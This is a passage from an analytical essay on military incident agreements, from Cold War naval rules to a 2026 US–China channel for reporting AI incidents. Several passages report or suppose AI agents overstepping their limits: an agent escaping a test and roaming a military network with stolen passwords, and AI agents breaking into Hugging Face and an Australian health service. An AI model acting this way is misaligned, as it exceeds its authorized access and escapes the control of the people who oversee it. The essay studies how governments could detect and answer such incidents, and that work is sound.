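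The agreement also covers interference with missile warning systems, which is one way to induce a malfunction. If one side sees signs of interference with its own system, and this could lead to nuclear war, it must notify the other side.

Neither side can check such a notice, so an attacker could send a false one. In 1971 that mattered little, because nobody would have believed that hundreds of missiles had launched by accident. A false notice would be more useful to an attacker after a single shot from a patrol vessel. A state may also fail to give notice even though it has agreed to. India and Pakistan used almost the same wording in their Lahore memorandum of 1999, yet India stayed silent for two days after the BrahMos launch.

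### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other and staged mock attacks. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a Soviet bomber that made several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex* in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, or INCSEA, in May 1972. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, ships must avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and use accepted international signals. They must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. Aircraft commanders must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side. Each side normally announces dangerous exercises three to five days ahead, and each reports incidents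 through naval attachés. The two sides meet once a year to review these incidents.

Under the Cold War incident agreements, a captain who aims a missile launcher at another ship breaks the rules whether he means to fire, frighten the crew or run a drill. A photograph is enough to prove the breach, so nobody needs to see his orders, and the remedy is for him to stop. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes the American admiral who led the first review in 1973 as telling his delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right.

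By making threatening behavior rarer, the rules also make a breach stronger evidence of a real attack. Suppose two navies meet 1,000 times a year, and one encounter in 100,000 is a real attack, which always begins with somebody aiming missiles. If crews also aim missiles for show in one encounter in 20, missiles are aimed about 50 times a year, and each time the chance of a real attack is about 0.02%. If a rule cuts aiming for show to one encounter in 1,000, missiles are aimed about once a year, but the chance that the attack is real rises to about 1%. This is a problem for a navy whose software sometimes aims at passing ships by mistake, because its errors would look more threatening than before the rule.

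### Whether incidents fell, and why

Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. Other counts show a smaller change. According to a review of Winkler's book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, the book lists about 250 hostile encounters before the agreement and more than 300 reportable incidents since. That is roughly nine a year before 1972 and seven a year from then until 2016, and the later figure includes incidents with China. The sources evidently count different things, and the agreement gave crews a reason to report minor breaches they might once have ignored. Winkler and John Lehman, navy secretary in the 1980s, thought that incidents with the Soviet navy had dropped substantially.

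American–Soviet relations were improving in 1972, so the two navies might have become less confrontational even without that year's Incidents at Sea Agreement. The better evidence that the agreement worked comes from periods when relations were bad. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war without a serious incident. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped.

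The reviews also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes eight alleged Soviet violations against the USS *Harlan County* in April 1980. American officials considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser objected that the review was the place to complain about violations. The delegation went but declined the lavish social programme. Lehman later said that the Soviets dropped practices the Americans had complained about, and that the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

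A member of the American delegation thought the Soviet navy wanted to keep the agreement going partly because it valued the prestige of dealing directly with the US Navy, which set it apart from the other Soviet services. The two countries also agreed on most of the law of the sea, since both wanted their fleets to sail freely.

Still, the agreement could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage. The two governments settled the legal dispute the following year. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement only changed the form of the two countries' confrontation and did not ease the tension between them. That may be true, but when there are fewer mock attacks, captains have fewer chances to mistake one for a real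 attack.

### The US–China talks

In October 1994, China sent fighters to intercept an American aircraft that was tracking a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea. The United States proposed an agreement on maritime and air safety in December 1996, according to Thayer (2012), and the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular talks between the two militaries, with working groups and special meetings, but did not set rules of conduct like those of 1972. The two countries adopted such rules only in 2014, in a separate memorandum.

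The US-China talks have stopped repeatedly for political reasons. The Diplomat's *PLA No-Shows US-China Maritime Safety Talks* (2020) reports that American officials waited in December 2020 for a three-day video conference that the Chinese side never joined. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 in retaliation for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Chinese officials also left several Pentagon calls unanswered that week, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. The working group met in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024). The two militaries have since met about twice a year.

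In 1980, by contrast, the Americans went to Moscow precisely when they had something to complain about. Shugart thinks Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour, and tries to discourage American operations near China by making them seem riskier. If he is right, rules that made encounters safer would work against Chinese policy.

Pedrozo opposed a US–China version of the 1972 agreement for several reasons. China claims a right to restrict military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and the United States rejects that claim, so the United States could regard a surveillance voyage as lawful while China regarded it as a provocation. Chinese civilian vessels also did much of the harassment. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped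 in front of the ship. Rules between navies would not have bound the cargo ships. Pedrozo also argued that China's navy was too small to deserve such an agreement, but that objection is no longer serious.

Others see more value in the talks. An article from the Institute of Regional Studies in Pakistan credits them with helping to reduce conflicts and accidents in the western Pacific. An unnamed military expert in the Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) says that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation. Neither supports the claim with incident counts. The talks did let the two sides discuss the April 2001 collision between an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter, which killed the Chinese pilot, but the special meeting took place in September, five months later. The agreement seems much more useful for reviewing past incidents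 than for handling a new one.

### Rules written for crews

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and hit it. Shugart points out that this behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Britain and Russia agreed to close this gap in their own version of the agreement. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021) deletes the word "manned" from the definitions and forbids ships from deliberately jamming the other side's communications. It also forbids aircraft from jamming the other side's "systems" at all, which presumably include satellite navigation. The protocol was not yet in force when the British government published it in June 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine eight months later.

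The US–China memorandum of 2014 has similar gaps. Its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. It directs commanders not to shine lasers at people, but does not prohibit them from blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. It also calls for ships to communicate on radio frequencies that an uncrewed vessel might not use.

The 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities offers a model for handling interference. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) summarizes the agreement, which covers unintentional border crossings and interference with command networks. A force that detects harmful interference can notify the other side, which must stop it if its own activities are the cause. Neither side has to establish why the interference began. A similar rule would suit the case of the crew who jammed State A's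 vessel while protecting their own base from drones, if their government had signed it.

### The Autonomous Incidents Agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules of the road for autonomous ships and aircraft, and could also include advance notice of deployments in disputed areas, military consultations and a hotline. They also suggested marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio broadcasts, and closing some areas to them.

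Later versions of the proposal are more specific. In 2024 CNAS proposed adding uncrewed craft to the existing US–China agreements, then negotiating common radio frequencies and a promise not to blind the other side's navigation sensors. It also proposed a way for a state to announce that it has lost control of a craft. During a crisis, either side could name areas where its uncrewed craft would be unarmed.

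The table compares these measures, together with a regular review like that of 1972, under the four explanations for an incident.

| Provision | Accident | Induced malfunction | Unauthorized act | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Fewer close encounters | A ban on jamming removes one cause | A breach alerts the capital | Little use as an excuse |
| Areas closed to armed craft | Fewer targets within reach | A spoofed craft may still stray in | A breach alerts the capital | Being there is already a breach |
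| Marking | Crews expect a machine's errors | Shows a saboteur which craft to target | Little help | Prepares an excuse |
| Advance notice | Crews can keep clear | Little help | Exposes craft that the capital did not announce | An attack can pass for a failed test |
| Loss-of-control signal | Warns others, if the operator notices in time | Fails if the false position looks correct | A commander may not send it | Provides an alibi |
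| Hotline | Quick explanation | Both sides can compare recordings | The capital may not yet know | An attacker can call too |
| Regular review | Can reveal a repeated fault | Both sides can compare recordings | Shows the capital what its officers do | Repeated "accidents" stand out |

The first two provisions are the hardest for an attacker to exploit, because the other side can see for itself whether a vessel came too close or entered a closed area. With marking and loss-of-control signals, it has to trust the owner to use them honestly.

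### What an observer can see

A remotely controlled patrol vessel and an autonomous one can look and move exactly alike. The difference is in the software, and the same vessel may switch between the two modes mid-voyage. According to CNAS, rivals also cannot readily verify the conditions under which a craft will fire. Ownership may be unclear too, since states sell uncrewed craft to one another and private companies operate some under contract. China's use of cargo ships against the *Impeccable* suggests how a government might exploit that uncertainty.

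A rival can check a craft's position, speed, lights and radio broadcasts much more easily than its code, which it may not be able to inspect at all. Horowitz and Scharre see this as the main advantage of rules of conduct, which apply to what a craft observably does.

Marking lacks this advantage. A navy might hide a craft's autonomy to avoid blame for relying on a machine, or it might mark a remotely controlled vessel as autonomous so it could later blame the software. If a guilty state would display the mark as readily as an innocent one, B would learn no more about intent from the mark than from A's denial. Horowitz and Scharre accept that markings would work only if states had strong reasons to be truthful. They add that levels of autonomy are hard to define and that operators have misunderstood their own machines. A more modest mark could indicate only that a vessel cannot answer radio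 calls or will not give way. Other crews could test that claim and use it to avoid a collision.

### Writing rules for a machine

The Soviet Union wanted the 1972 agreement to set fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy insisted on general standards of conduct. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Richard Moss suggests reconsidering fixed distances. American commanders must defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, which is hard to recognize when a jet approaches at high speed. Radar can easily measure the jet's distance. Pedrozo feared that China would use minimum distances to push American surveillance ships away from its coast.

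The case for numerical limits is stronger when no one is aboard. A captain can interpret "well clear", but a programmer eventually has to choose a figure, and two navies that choose different figures may each think the other has broken the rule. However, a rival who knows the figure can exploit it. If a vessel always turns away at 500 metres, the rival's ships can herd it out of a fishing ground. CNAS also warns that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft just to see how it reacts.

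Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could also declare unilaterally that its autonomous craft will fire only if someone fires on them. If every state did the same, no machine would shoot first. But rivals cannot verify the programming, and the software must also recognize an attack correctly, which the underwater vehicles in the legal scenario failed to do.

### Making a false alarm expensive

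A loss-of-control signal could help an innocent state more than any other measure if it arrives before the harm. If State A had announced ten minutes before the shot that its vessel was not responding, the frigate could have moved away. But an operator may lose the radio link to a vessel even though its software is working, and may still have the link when a vessel is about to misidentify a target.

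An attacker could send the same signal and then open fire. The agreement could discourage this by letting the other side disable or sink any craft whose owner has declared it out of control. An innocent owner would lose little, since it has already lost control of the craft and should want it stopped, but an attacker would be giving B permission to destroy the weapon before it could fire. The 1971 agreement similarly requires the owner of a nuclear weapon to render it harmless or destroy it. B would still need time to act, so the signal would count in A's favour only if it came well before the shot.

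Annual reviews offer a slower check. One unexplained approach proves little, but if A's vessels malfunction near B's ships six times in a year and near nobody else's, B can demand a repair without accusing A. B would also need to know how often the vessels met other navies, because a software fault should show up in those encounters too. Reviews suit frequent, small incidents, like most of those the Americans and Soviets discussed, but a navy that has just lost eleven sailors will not wait for the annual meeting to respond.

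States also have to be able to follow the rules without giving up too much. Horowitz and Scharre recall that older laws of war required warships to stop and search merchant vessels before sinking them. Submarines in the First World War had to surface to do this, which put them in danger, and the rules collapsed. An uncrewed vessel that constantly broadcasts its position would be just as exposed, so navies would probably switch the broadcasts off when they expected a fight. CNAS would let either side exempt its craft from most of the measures at any time. That makes an agreement easier to sign, but a state planning a disguised attack could keep its vessels under the rules until the last moment. An innocent state that exempted its craft in a crisis would also look as if it were preparing for war.

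### Where the proposal stands

No two governments are publicly known to have signed an autonomous incidents agreement. There was some early interest in China. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

The existing naval talks would be an obvious place to negotiate one. In Shanghai in November 2026, the two militaries reviewed the 2014 memorandum and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention uncrewed craft, although the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents two months earlier.

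The United States could start by declaring on its own that it will apply the 2014 rules to its uncrewed vessels and to China's, as the experts in the tabletop exercise recommended. Shugart warns that Beijing might suspect the United States of trying to write the rules. But China would not have to trust Washington's motives, because it could observe whether American vessels followed the rules.

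## The US–China channel for AI incidents, 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Unlike the Cold War agreements, which set rules of behaviour for warships, this one sets no rules of behaviour. As far as is publicly known, neither government has said who will run the channel or what counts as an incident.

### How the agreement came about

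In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Chinese officials echoed that wording in 2026 when they wrote that AI must stay under human control. The 2024 statement covered only the decision to use the weapons, not the software that warns of an attack or the networks that carry orders.

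Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. At first the talks seemed to be mainly about criminals and terrorists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. He did not mention incidents in the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

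Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. American officials proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The talks left out American controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). It accepted within a week. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the channel immediately afterwards. That haste probably explains why they published so little detail.

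### The two texts

The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

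| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as his preferred name for AI in general, not for the far-better-than-human AI that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter, so the difference in wording may mean nothing. But an American official who wanted to keep an embarrassing failure out of the channel could argue that a drone's autopilot is not "super intelligence". In May, both governments also endorsed "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, as Liu (2026) argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

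The Chinese text also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel, which suggests that the channel is not primarily military.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

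Bessent was more specific on television the next day, but his statements were inconsistent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule would forbid State A's patrol vessel from firing by itself, but the second might allow it, since firing a single missile is hardly a major action.

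China's published account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

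If Bessent's broader version is right, a government that says its weapon fired without a human decision would be admitting that it broke the understanding. That makes the excuse less attractive to an attacker, but it also gives an innocent government another reason to hide a weapon's autonomy. Mistakes can also happen with humans involved. In spring 2026, people were ready to board the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error.

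### What the governments have not settled

Trade officials have done most of the negotiating so far. One practical reason, according to a Fudan University commentary written after the May summit, is that the trade teams already met often. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the foreign ministry led the Chinese side in the earlier round of AI talks.

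Trade negotiators can set up a channel, but they would be poorly placed to answer an overnight message about a military network. China could give the job to its foreign ministry's arms control department, which already handles AI. Washington has no single equivalent, with responsibility spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), another Reuters story.

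Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. That description does not define "serious". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a technical failure could look like an attack.

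It may also be unclear which government should report an incident. The spies who used Claude, an American model, in 2025 were probably Chinese. Washington could say that China should have reported the campaign because the operators were Chinese, and Beijing could say that the United States should have because an American company owned the model. The same question arises when a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese model that anyone can download.

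The channel also leaves unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about incidents in other countries. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise.

The owner may not know that it has anything to report. OpenAI did not discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion ended. A channel that depends on the owner's alert would have carried no warning that week, so the victim needs a way to ask.

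Neither text specifies whether it covers military systems. The American proposal was about threats to national security, so it would presumably cover an attack on a military network, but a misfiring weapon might fall under the separate military memorandum instead. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the memorandum. Negotiators had hoped to finish it before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it.

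It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange on AI was a separate meeting. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for one, and The Korea Times had interpreted the American wording as referring to the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Red lines and a military hotline

About two weeks before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals that deal with intent more directly. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

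Sisson proposes that the United States and China let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. She reasons that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell the resulting attack from one that was ordered.

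This rule, like the Cold War ban on aiming missiles for show, could make a real attack easier to recognize, but any accident that still happened would look more as if someone had ordered it.

How much the rule restricts depends on what counts as starting an attack. An officer might approve a mission to map the other side's military networks, and ten hours later the agent might enter a nuclear command system that the officer had never heard of. A human started the mission but did not choose that target. Requiring approval for every target would close this gap but lose much of the speed that makes such agents attractive. The rule also covers attacks but not spying. Both begin with the same break-in, so a defender who finds an agent inside a nuclear command network cannot tell whether it is there to copy files or destroy them.

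Jiang proposes similar red lines. AI would not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare would have some protection. He also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" the same way, so that they cannot use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen understanding show why a shared definition would be useful.

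Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that two automated systems could fight before anyone can intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before understanding what happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

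The last label seems the most useful, because an honest government can use it within minutes, like "unexplained" in the 1971 US–Soviet agreement. Jiang's list could also use two more labels. One would be for a system that an outsider seems to have tampered with, which would cover induced malfunctions. The other would be for an agent that does not appear to belong to the government that received the question.

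The unofficial talks have laid some groundwork for a shared threshold. In the thirteenth round, experts discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what "loss of control" means, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. Governments could attach deadlines to such tiers, such as one hour for anything that touches a military network and one day for a break-in at a company.

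Another paper from Tsinghua CISS suggests that the official dialogue start with misuse of AI by nonstate actors, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. That subject is easier because neither government has to suspect the other, but starting there would postpone the hardest case, an incident in which one government does suspect the other.

### An AI agent in a military network, hour by hour

Suppose the software that schedules fuel and spare parts for American forces in the Pacific begins to lose records. Within an hour, its operators find an AI agent using stolen passwords to move between servers, and they trace the agent to a contractor of the Chinese military. The agent may have escaped from a test, somebody may have hijacked the contractor's computers, or Beijing may be crippling American supply lines before a blockade of Taiwan. Washington puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 50%.

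The table follows the next day, assuming that the channel works and that both sides use it.

| Hours after discovery | Message or event | What Washington can check | Would an attacker do the same? | Estimated chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Washington asks whose agent it is and lists the addresses and passwords it is using | Not applicable | Not applicable | 50% |
| 2 | No reply | Nothing | Yes, to gain time | 50% |
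| 4 | Beijing says that the incident is unexplained and under investigation | Nothing | Yes | 48% |
| 6 | The agent stops | That it has stopped | Perhaps, once it has done enough damage | 37% |
| 9 | Beijing lists the stolen passwords and the hidden ways back into the network | Each item, against American logs | Rarely, because it would lose its access | 15% |
| 24 | Chinese ships and aircraft have made no unusual movements | Satellite images and radar | Not if the attack was a first step | 5% |

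The estimates apply Bayes' theorem to illustrative figures. They assume that Beijing would send the message at hour 4 in 85 cases out of 100 if it were innocent and in 80 if it were guilty. The corresponding figures are 80 and 50 for stopping the agent, 50 and 15 for an accurate list, and 95 and 30 for quiet ships and aircraft. Silence for two hours is equally likely either way. As in the earlier examples, the calculation treats these steps as independent.

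Beijing's explanation lowers the estimate by only about two percentage points. Nearly all the rest of the drop comes from things Washington can check for itself, the last of which does not require a channel.

The channel is still useful in the first hours, because the owner can learn from Washington's question where to look. If the agent escaped from a test, the contractor can use the addresses to find it and shut it down. But an attacker can also learn from the question what the Americans have found, and switch to other passwords. Washington might therefore send only part of its list.

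The list at hour 9 is the most informative message because a guilty government would give something up by sending it. It also discloses little secret information, since the passwords are American and Washington will change them anyway. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan similarly recommends beginning with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. But an honest list may be incomplete, as the conflicting first accounts of the Hugging Face break-in suggest. If Washington later found a hidden entry point that Beijing had not listed, its suspicion would rise again, perhaps unfairly.

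If the contractor cannot stop the agent, Beijing could invite Washington to disable the contractor's servers, much as a navy that says it has lost control of a vessel could let a rival sink it. Beijing's offer would be weaker evidence of innocence than the navy's, because an attacker might have other servers ready elsewhere.

Software could undermine this process by acting before anyone sends a message. American defensive AI might disable the contractor's servers two minutes after it detects the agent. If those servers also support a Chinese air defence unit, officers in China will see an American attack without knowing what prompted it. Each government would then have to ask about one action and explain another, so the channel would have to carry messages in both directions at once.

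None of this works if the agent is in a nuclear command network. Reuters reports that the experts think leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A noncommittal message after four hours of silence would be useless. Keeping agents out of such networks matters much more than explaining their presence afterwards.

### The calls of February 2023

The wait may be longer than four hours. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said it was a civilian weather balloon that winds had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

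As far as is publicly known, the balloon involved no AI, but the dispute was also about accident or intent. Some American officials later suspected that it was a spy balloon that winds had blown off its planned route. If so, both governments were partly right, and a conversation might have helped. Chinese diplomats did offer an explanation, but the Chinese military would not discuss it.

China had already cut military communications in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two presidents agreed to restart high-level talks only in November 2023 (Teng and Abbugao, 2024). The refusal is therefore better evidence about political quarrels than about how China handles accidents. That is little comfort, because an AI incident could easily happen during such a quarrel. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), China also suspended crisis channels during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96,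 after the Belgrade embassy bombing and after the 2001 aircraft collision.

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes American announcements of new military channels with China as a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect. The title recalls a Chinese argument that a crisis line only encourages the United States to keep taking risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. This argument is weaker for AI than for surveillance flights, because a Chinese AI agent could escape into an American network as easily as an American one could escape into a Chinese network, and Beijing would then want somebody in Washington to answer its call.

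China may be slow to reply even if it is willing. Freeman says that junior Chinese officers cannot take the initiative with Americans, and that nobody replies until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. This delay is a serious problem for a channel that requires an explanation, but less so for one that requires an acknowledgement. The leaders could approve a standard message in advance, so that a duty officer would only have to fill in the time and the network. The message would confirm that someone had received the addresses and could start looking for the agent, though it would show nothing about intent.

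American officials say that communication has improved. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, called it "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). His remark is weak evidence that Beijing would answer during a crisis, because relations were fairly good that summer and he was speaking at the Chinese embassy, at an event for the Chinese army's anniversary, where he was unlikely to criticise China.

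### Talking without verification

Even if both sides answer, neither has to prove what it says. Lonergan points out that the agreements include no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development, so she judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

That is the right standard, but an attacker could still use the channel to gain time. If Beijing were behind the attack on the fuel network, saying it was investigating might give it several more hours to do damage. Washington can limit this danger by isolating the network and changing its passwords while it waits, which it can do without accusing anyone. The agreement should not require a victim to hold back from such steps in exchange for a message.

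Reporting thresholds that each side sets for itself are harder to work with than agreed ones. If China and the United States had agreed to report every break-in to a military network, China's silence about a large one would be suspicious. Without such an agreement, silence might mean only that China considered the incident minor. The government with the lower threshold would also reveal more of its failures and learn less in return, so it would probably raise its threshold until the channel carried hardly any reports.

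A narrow list would be easier to agree on than a general definition of a serious incident. It could start with any AI agent that enters the other side's military networks without its own side's authorization, whatever the damage. This would leave out authorized spying, which neither government will report. If an agent escaped from a spying mission, its owner could not send an honest alert without admitting to the mission.

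Chinese researchers have argued more generally for talking despite distrust. A discussion hosted by Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, starts from the idea that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. Another of the centre's texts warns that deep mistrust makes AI-enabled cyber incidents easy to misinterpret as deliberate escalation (Tsinghua CISS). If that is right, distrust is a reason to have the channel as well as an obstacle to it.

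The argument is persuasive only if officials use the channel for several small incidents before the first serious one. They would then know whom to call and how the other side usually words its messages, so they would be more likely to notice an unusual one.

Regular tests of the channel would help, and they don't require agreement on thresholds. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long exchanged test messages every hour. If Beijing stopped answering such tests during a quarrel over Taiwan, Washington would learn that the channel was closed before it needed to ask about an incident involving an AI agent.
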